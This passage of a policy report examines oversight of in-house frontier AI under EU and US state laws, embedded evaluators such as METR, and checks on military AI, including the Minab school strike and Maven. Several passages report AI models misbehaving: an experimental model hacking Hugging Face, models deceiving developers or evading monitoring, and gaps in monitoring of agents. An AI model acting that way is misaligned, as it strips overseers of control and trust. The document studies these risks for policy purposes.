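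The AI Office gets test results and descriptions of a model's abilities in a separate Model Report, which is due only when a company places the model on the market. If a model stays in-house, the Office may see the company's policy and hear about accidents but learn little about what the model can do. The Code requires a company to update a Model Report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined", for instance because the model has gained new tools. The company decides whether that has happened. Kwon and Casper point out that this arrangement depends on self-reporting, with no independent monitoring.

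### Three American states

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

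The three laws share much of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ basic calculations, and put most duties on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish a safety report on a model before releasing it. But they require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, and the model could contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control.

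| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties |
| Who receives summaries of in-house risk | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, apparently with the agency's agreement |
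| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In California, a developer can set a schedule other than quarterly for the summaries just by telling the state in writing, although commentators, including Kwon and Casper, usually call them quarterly. In New York, the regulator has to agree to a different schedule, according to the codified text, New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

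The summaries also depend on the company's own decisions. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of in-house risk but leaves the timing of assessments to the company's safety framework, which the company must write, publish and follow. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", but the law does not define "extensively". Still, a company that promises monthly tests and skips them breaks the law, and California's attorney general can seek a fine.

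Regulators don't have to do much with a summary once they receive it. California's emergency office must review reports of critical safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to review the summaries. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and it has no right to the test data behind them. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but an official who suspects one has no obvious way to confirm it. New York's office may share the summaries with other agencies, while California's law allows this only for incident reports and reports from employees.

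California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A State Assembly analysis of the bill records amendments that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, and that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. When an experimental OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 on a plain reading required OpenAI to report the break-in only if it caused death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, or if the model had deceived OpenAI to get round the company's controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke such behaviour would not count.

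Registration solves part of the circular problem. From January 2027, a large developer must file a statement with New York or Illinois before developing a frontier model there, so the duty no longer depends on a sale. The statement covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people, but it does not have to list the company's models. In Illinois the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, which is very little for a company with $500 million in revenue.

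The revenue test makes some of a company's obligations depend on its sales. A company that had raised billions from investors, sold nothing and used its model only for research would have no revenue to count, unless its affiliates did. It would still have to report critical incidents, but it would be exempt from the requirements on summaries, the safety framework and the register. The leading developers all sell products at present, so the exemption may cover few companies or none. It would matter a great deal if one of them decided that its best model was worth more kept in-house.

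All three laws also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, and California's does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A contract to run a model on a classified network could therefore limit what the model's developer tells California.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York's regulator may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". These could include a list of in-house models or the data behind the summaries. The article also says that legislators removed the original bill's requirement for outside auditors.

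### What an Illinois auditor will see

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, requires a yearly audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies this as the most significant difference from the California and New York laws. Those laws require a developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment."

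Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying as large, whichever is later, a developer must hire an auditor with experience in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor has a right to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises, without taking notes or making copies.

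The auditor checks compliance with the law, which is narrower than safety. The audit report has to state whether the company substantially met the law's requirements, explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. One requirement is that the company follow its own framework, so a company with a vague framework might pass easily. An auditor could confirm that staff ran every promised test without having to judge whether the tests were any good.

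State officials see less than the auditor. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and anything that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain its redactions as far as those concerns allow.

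No one has done such an audit yet. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. The Illinois text also doesn't require companies to publish a safety framework until 2028, so the first auditors may have a short record to examine, although companies will already have published frameworks under California's law.

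### Proposals in Congress

Federal law could override these state requirements. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress passed such a law without its own audit requirement, the Illinois requirement could be overridden before the first audit took place.

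If regulators could block only the release of a model, the company could still use it in-house. Disclosure rules might reach further. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on a Senate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. A proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would address in-house use more directly by requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

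The same group signed a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The signatories, who included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". They also wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat proposed in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic risks. A right to sue is less useful to people harmed by an in-house model, because they may not know what harmed them.

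### From January to April

Kwon and Casper use the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then changes every day to show the problem with fixed checkpoints. Invented figures illustrate how much the reports could miss.

Suppose a company tests an in-house model on 10 January 2027 and sends California a summary the same day. The model can read the company's code but cannot change it. Starting the next day, engineers retrain it daily on that code. In February they let it edit experimental programs and call on other models, and in March they let it start small training runs. The next summary is due on 10 April, 90 days after the first.

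Suppose also that the company's own rules require a new assessment whenever an update raises the model's score on a hacking test by more than 5%. Each daily update raises the score by 1%, so none triggers a new assessment. But the gains compound, and a model that solved 20% of the test's tasks in January solves 20% × 1.01⁹⁰, or about 49%, by 10 April. By then it also has permissions that nobody considered in the January assessment.

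A better rule would compare each version with the last one the company assessed, not the previous day's. The model would then cross the 5% line on the fifth day. But California leaves the company to write the rule, and even a good rule might not produce a report. SB 53's provision on "substantially modified" models concerns the public report that accompanies a release, so retraining an in-house model does not trigger it, however large the change.

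On 10 April, the company must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made. If it has made none since January, it may have nothing new to send. If it retested the model that week, officials could learn of the rise in the score three months after it began.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, giving a model new tools is a recognised reason to update its Model Report, which is better than waiting for a scheduled date. But a model that has never been on the market may have no Model Report to update. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could ask for the company's records, reconstruct those 90 days and say whether the company had followed its own rules, but this might happen most of a year later, when the model no longer existed.

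Kwon and Casper suggest tying assessments to events, such as a dangerous new ability or a new high-stakes use, and requiring companies to log every modification so that an inspector can check. They also consider a simpler trigger, a cap on the total computing power a company may use to run a model before the duties apply. Inspectors could verify compliance with a cap more easily than a company's description of its own work. But the duties would then apply to some harmless models that staff use heavily, and not to a dangerous one that they use rarely.

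### Assessors inside the companies

Someone who works alongside the developers might keep up with a model that changes daily. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

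OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. Delay matters more for in-house models than for public products, because a finding published three months late may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

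Anthropic compared METR's staff to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority. Bank examiners work for a government agency that the bank cannot turn away and that can order the bank to change its practices. METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, and it can report alarming findings to Anthropic and, subject to redaction, to the public. The September letter to the Senate, sent a month before Anthropic's announcement, complained that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

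There are also few outside assessors, because few people have the necessary skills. METR works inside both companies, so it can compare them. But an assessor that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to be tactful, and if the same few people check every developer, any problem they overlook will go unnoticed at all of them.

METR's published work suggests it is willing to be blunt. On 20 October it released a review of part of a risk report in which Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to how Anthropic had trained the models to behave well. But it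 called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

That reassurance is fragile. If the models are safe mainly because of what they cannot do, the argument weakens each time their abilities improve. METR's review described the situation in July, and the employees warned Axios about models that were hard to control in late November. The two accounts do not contradict each other, since they refer to different dates and perhaps to different models, but METR's conclusion cannot be assumed to still hold in November.

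METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, since details of how a model evaded monitoring could help somebody else do the same. The redactions allowed under the state laws could likewise give officials in Illinois too favourable a view, because they will receive a redacted audit report and may not know whether the missing passages reflect well or badly on the company.

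Two days after that review, METR reported that it had also found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its in-house AI agents.

### Research burdens and trade secrets

Developers can object that such duties slow down research and expose trade secrets. Kwon and Casper, who favour more oversight, accept that both concerns are legitimate.

No current law requires developers to carry out a full assessment before every experiment. California requires large developers to summarise assessments they have made under their own frameworks, which is little work for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Requiring a full assessment before every experiment would discourage research, since researchers try out many models that they later abandon. It would also discourage safety researchers, who sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can study it, and whose experiments would produce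 the most alarming results.

The objection is stronger against proposals to examine every model before internal deployment, because an in-house model may have no clear deployment date. Staff try it on one task, then on another, and after some weeks they depend on it. Kwon and Casper respond by basing duties on what a system does and can access. A rule could apply, for example, when a company first lets a model change the code that runs its business, or start training runs without a person's approval. A manager has to grant those permissions, which creates a dated record, and researchers could keep experimenting with models that don't have them.

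Stix and colleagues recommend that companies do much of this themselves. Each company would set up a board to oversee internal deployment decisions and a team to monitor them, limit who may use the most capable models, and describe each model's abilities and safeguards in writing before staff start using it. Selected employees and government agencies would receive that description, but not the public. They point out that makers of pesticides and new chemicals, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, already work under rules that apply before anything is on sale.

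The risk these duties pose to trade secrets depends on what the regulator collects. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would let a federal department obtain model weights, and thieves could then steal them from the department as well as from the company. A company could reasonably resist handing over a copy, or insist that officials examine the model on the company's premises. The state laws require much less. A competitor might learn roughly what an unreleased model can do from a leaked summary, which would have some value, but nobody could rebuild the model from it. All three states also exempt the summaries from public records requests and restrict which officials may read them.

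Kwon and Casper add that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines have long handled confidential information without publishing it. But those agencies employ specialists, and a state emergency office may well be unable to interpret raw test data from a frontier model. Giving such an office more information without more expert staff would increase the risk of leaks and might not improve oversight.

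John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends the states' present approach on different grounds, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing today's safety tests into a statute, where they would soon be out of date, but not against auditing. An auditor can check whether a company's account of its own tests is true even if the law doesn't specify the tests.

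## Who checks military and intelligence AI from inside the state?

In the United States, agency lawyers, weapons testers, inspectors general, congressional auditors and congressional committees can all examine military and intelligence AI, including classified systems. They can see records that customers, journalists and private plaintiffs could not easily get. But few of them can stop a system, and several have lost staff or leaders since 2025. In June 2026, President Trump also replaced the government's main policy on national security AI.

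### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks argues that AI makes all of these overseers less effective. The title refers to opaque AI inside a secretive state. In the excerpt published by the Miller Center, she warns that lawyers may be unable to trace a system's training data, especially if a contractor trained it, so they cannot tell whether the government obtained that data lawfully. Engineers also decide what the system prioritises, and the lawyers may not know enough to question their choices. Even before AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how some surveillance tools worked and gave a false account of them to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security surveillance in secret.

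Members of Congress may not learn that AI helped write an intelligence report or contributed to a weapon's failure, so they may not realise that an incident needs investigating. They also cannot count on officials to explain the technology. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group that Congress set up, interviewed many officials who freely admitted they did not understand basic AI concepts.

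Most of Deeks's remedies adapt existing procedures. Before a covert action, the president must approve it in writing and inform the congressional intelligence committees. Deeks wants Congress to pass a similar law for high-risk AI. Handrinos (2026) reports in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* that Deeks suggested presidential sign-off again in a March 2026 lecture. Deeks also proposes a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, regular reports to Congress, and a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Within the executive branch, several agencies would jointly review high-risk tools. She prefers procedural rules because politicians find them easier to agree on than limits on what AI may do.

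Deeks would also rely on outsiders with partial information. Allies, for example, may learn what tools American forces use in joint operations and can threaten to withdraw their help. She admits that none of these outsiders provides comprehensive oversight.

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, accepts the diagnosis but doubts that the remedies go far enough. In her review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), she points out that the covert action and war powers laws assume separate, identifiable events, such as a raid approved by the president. A battlefield AI system, however, may produce recommendations continuously. Congress would have to decide which of them it wanted to hear about, and its members might not understand what they were told.

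Presidential approval could still work if it covered a use of AI, such as recommending targets in a particular war, and lapsed whenever the system changed substantially. Congress would still lack expertise, however. Patel also doubts that technology companies will restrain the agencies they are eager to supply, or that agencies will volunteer much information.

Patel wants to make agencies disclose more about their AI. Congress has already required the government to consider declassifying important opinions of the surveillance court. The published versions, though partly blacked out, have shown the public how secret programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the court. She concludes that agencies could reveal more about AI than people assume. She also wants minimum staffing for internal oversight offices, and an independent board like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board but better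 funded. The existing board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members.

### What each overseer can do

| Overseer | What it may see | What it can stop | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency and military lawyers | What the programme's managers or commanders show them | A purchase they find unlawful, unless superiors get a different opinion | Almost nothing |
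| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Test plans and results, including classified ones | Full-rate production of a major weapon, until the director has reported on it | An unclassified annual report |
| Pentagon inspector general | Nearly all department records, and contractors' records by subpoena | Nothing directly | Reports without their classified passages |
| Government Accountability Office | Pentagon records, but fewer from intelligence agencies | Nothing | Reports, after a security review |
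| Congressional committees | Classified briefings and documents, mostly chosen by the executive | Funding, and senior appointments in the Senate | Hearings and reports, without classified details |

Pentagon policy requires a lawyer to review every new weapon before the department buys it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, imposes a similar duty, but the United States never ratified the protocol. The lawyer asks whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether troops can direct it at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. These questions work better for a missile, which behaves much the same way for years, than for software that engineers keep retraining and that may recognise vehicles well in one country and badly in another. The reviews are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how the lawyers handle this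 variation.

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks. Their removal gives their successors a reason to hesitate before objecting.

The Pentagon's weapons testers come closest to having a veto. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the armed services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. The director approves plans for realistic trials, and a major weapon generally cannot enter full-rate production until the director has reported the results to Congress. That power is less useful for software, which has no production line and which the Pentagon can buy through a faster process. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the director's office to 46 people, about half its previous size, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere.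 The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has described the role of weapons testers as "reactive" and suggested ways to involve them earlier.

The Pentagon's inspector general can audit a classified programme and demand documents from its contractors. But the defence secretary may block an investigation that involves operational plans or intelligence if he decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then notify Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

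The Defense Department's inspector general has examined at least the management of AI. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, published with redactions, looked at how that office governs and buys AI and made two recommendations. The office had already carried out one and had agreed to the other. This kind of review can improve procedures, but it does not show whether a particular targeting tool works.

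GAO audits the executive branch for Congress and publishes most of what it finds. It has less power over the intelligence agencies, because it cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. Its October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, is the fullest recent public account of the Pentagon's own checks. It examines Responsible AI, the department's programme for keeping its AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs this programme and also leads the adoption of AI across the department, so the same officials promote and supervise the technology. The office answered to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025 and now answers to an under secretary, one level lower.

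The programme had been neglected. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises GAO's findings, reports that the programme's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. Officials in four parts of the department said that during those months they had run into problems colleagues could have helped with. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts and was unlikely to fill the others during its restructuring. In April, 29 of the programme's 64 planned tasks were unfinished.

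GAO also asked ten military services, commands and agencies about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said none of their system's requirements matched the principles of Responsible AI, four had not identified its operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its output. The Marine Corps said the programme's tools were unavailable on classified systems, where outsiders can help least. The Air Force complained that suppliers' models came with too little information about their data and algorithms.

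Ten cases cannot represent the department's use of AI. By February 2026 it had counted 378 uses and thought the true number was probably higher. The audit took about two years, and GAO collected the answers in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy told the armed forces to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter for the council and deal with the staff shortage, but GAO cannot make it carry them out. In an older report, GAO had urged the department to identify which staff belong to its AI workforce. That recommendation was still open as of September 2025, and the department had provided no new information.

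Congressional committees have the most power, because they can withhold money. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell them within 30 days about any change to its directive on autonomous weapons, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. But committees depend heavily on what the executive tells them. Deeks writes in Just Security that thin staffing, limited expertise and politics hinder oversight. Patel, citing Deeks's book, adds that both parties regard AI as essential to competing with China, so members may not want to slow it down.

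### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

Until June 2026, these overseers could hold agencies to National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024. The framework issued with it divided risky AI into uses that agencies had to avoid and "high-impact" uses that needed safeguards. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to remove humans from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight.

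A use counted as high-impact if AI served as a main basis for decisions that could seriously harm people's rights or safety, or national security. Agencies had to test these systems, assess their risks, train their operators and list them in an annual inventory. Oversight staff had to report every year to the head of their agency and, as far as practicable, publish an unclassified version.

Some of the framework's bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful, agencies could waive the safeguards, and nothing required them to publish their inventories. In 2025, Patel proposed declassifying parts of the inventories or publishing summaries of them. The requirement to compile the inventories lasted less than two years.

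On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must ensure that their AI follows the law and is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines these terms; a controllable system, for example, is one whose operation and results people can monitor and correct. Agencies must also test their systems, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard testing methods to the White House. The assurance pillar also limits what suppliers may do to a system that the military relies on.

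The memorandum's accountability pillar forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The last phrase adds little, since unlawful surveillance is already illegal. The pillar also requires agencies to respect the Constitution and the laws that protect American citizens' privacy. Foreign civilians are covered only by the general requirement to obey applicable law. Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations, but the memorandum assigns no one to check that they do. It mentions neither Congress nor inspectors general and, as is standard in presidential orders, creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

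The published text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent of NSM-25's list of banned uses. A ban could have reappeared in a classified annex or in a policy on AI in national security systems, both due by 3 September 2026. The policy must contain reporting requirements and follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules have their own high-impact category, so some of the old safeguards may have survived. But NSPM-11 does not require the agencies to publish the policy, and the public cannot read the annex. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, but it had a public framework that outsiders could cite against an agency.

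The administration defends the change by arguing that earlier rules imposed "undue bureaucracy" and slowed the military while rivals adopted AI with little concern for human oversight or civil liberties. It also regards the chain of command itself as a safeguard. An officer who answers for a decision has a reason to find out whether the software works, but a long list of procedures can let everyone involved say they followed the rules.

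That argument depends on somebody holding the officer to account afterwards. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), published by Foreign Policy in Focus, Brian Hudson objects that the Pentagon is speeding up the process of turning data into strikes without any rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public explanation when civilians suffer grave harm.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

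NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is public and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel notes that the directive does not specify what level is appropriate, who decides, or who would be responsible if a weapon broke the laws of war.

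The main check in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is that senior officials must review a weapon before its development and again before its deployment, unless it is exempt, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

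The new version was due by 3 September 2026. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December, so it may have missed the deadline or issued the new version without making it public. If it has issued one, the defence committees should know because of the 30-day rule.

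A week after NSPM-11 appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect people if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgement. The six questions listed by his office included how the department would prevent AI-enabled weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He asked for answers by 26 June, but a single senator cannot compel a reply.

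The Pentagon has begun reorganising for more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Two months later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's planners already had deadlines to meet.

The directive's definition also leaves out much of the AI that armed forces now rely on. Software that recommends a target and waits for a person to approve it does not select and attack by itself, so it needs no senior review under these rules. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software, from merging sensor data to picking targets and deciding when to strike, as a weapon in its own right. Many more systems would then need review, including some that only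 sort data, and the workload could overwhelm the officials responsible. But under the current rules, a small drone that attacks on its own may need approval from the department's most senior officials, while software that helps choose thousands of targets does not.

### The Minab school strike

Maven is software of the second kind. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone footage and other imagery. The current version, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. According to Hudson, the Pentagon made it a permanent programme in March 2026, and it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

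One of those strikes hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. President Trump publicly blamed Iran before the American investigation was finished.

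Most of what the public knows about the cause of the strike comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account in a partisan newsletter, under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed, so the headline is too simple in blaming only AI. The cuts had affected the office responsible for protecting civilians, one of the Pentagon's internal checks. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

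Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if Bloomberg's account is right. Software that correctly matches an old record to a building can still recommend a school, and whether that is a software fault depends on whether Maven should have flagged the record as old. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but someone who approves a recommendation in seconds provides much less protection than someone who spends an hour checking it. Anthropic's Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

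Maven's records might settle several of these questions by showing how old the images were, what the software displayed and how long anyone spent looking at it, but the Pentagon has not released them. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The same article cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review. On 13 July members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

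The Pentagon may have good reasons to withhold details such as which sensors it used and how it chooses targets during a war. Those reasons do not apply to the age of a satellite image of a school that no longer exists, or to how many people worked in the civilian protection office.

Minab was also an unusually visible failure. Reporters knew where the missiles had landed and that the victims were children, so they could ask officials specific questions. Many strikes leave much less evidence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Reported harm increased after the technology arrived. The United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the increase does not prove that AI was responsible,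 but it casts doubt on the claim that AI makes strikes safer. The Pentagon could test that claim properly with its own records.

Palantir now emphasises civilian protection when promoting its military software. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links this to the challenge the company expects in a divided Washington. Committee majorities control subpoenas, so lawmakers who could only ask for the Minab findings in July may be able to subpoena them after the new Congress meets in January 2027.

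### Britain and China

Britain has stronger controls over intelligence data than over military AI. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, its intelligence agencies need a warrant to keep and examine bulk personal datasets, which mostly cover people of no interest to the agencies. A minister issues the warrant, and a senior judge must approve it before it takes effect. The judge can therefore stop an agency from using such a dataset to train a model, whereas GAO could only criticise its use afterwards. However, Parliament loosened the rules in 2024 for datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies wanted to use them for machine learning. A judge now approves categories of such data, and the agencies can add individual datasets to an approved category themselves. The judges also have no control over the accuracy of models trained on the data.

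The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see classified material, but it generally cannot examine ongoing operations, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports. In 2025 the committee complained publicly that it had too few staff and that the Cabinet Office, part of the government it oversees, controlled its resources.

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so international law obliges it to review new weapons, but it does not publish the individual reviews. Since late 2024, its Ministry of Defence has required a named senior officer to take responsibility for AI in each part of the armed forces, but that is internal policy, as in the United States. Britain is no more open about civilian casualties. It has acknowledged killing one civilian in its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which involved thousands of bombs and missiles.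 Airwars and other monitors find that figure implausible. British governments can set up a judge-led inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, and one is now examining alleged unlawful killings by special forces in Afghanistan. It began in 2023, at least ten years after the events it is investigating.

Much less is known about China. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. China's rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, and its Data Security Law leaves military data to the Commission. The civilian regulators that supervise chatbots therefore have no evident role in military AI. China has told other governments that people should keep control of weapons, and in November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China has joined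 Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, but has published little about how it conducts them.

China's army has auditors, political officers and discipline inspectors, and they can be formidable. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, for corruption. But these officials enforce loyalty and honest accounting for the Party, and a loyal, honest general can still rely on software that misidentifies targets. Foreign governments cannot tell whether anyone in the Chinese state has the job of finding such errors, or the authority to stop the use of software that makes them.

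## Can the companies that supply the state control how it uses their models?

A company that supplies a model to an army can write conditions into the contract and train the model to refuse certain tasks. But once the model runs on a classified network, the company may be unable to see how the army uses it. Anthropic tried to keep two conditions on the Pentagon's use of its model, Claude. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a security risk, and the lawsuits that followed put on record how little of the Pentagon's use Anthropic could see or prevent.

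### Why armed forces buy commercial models

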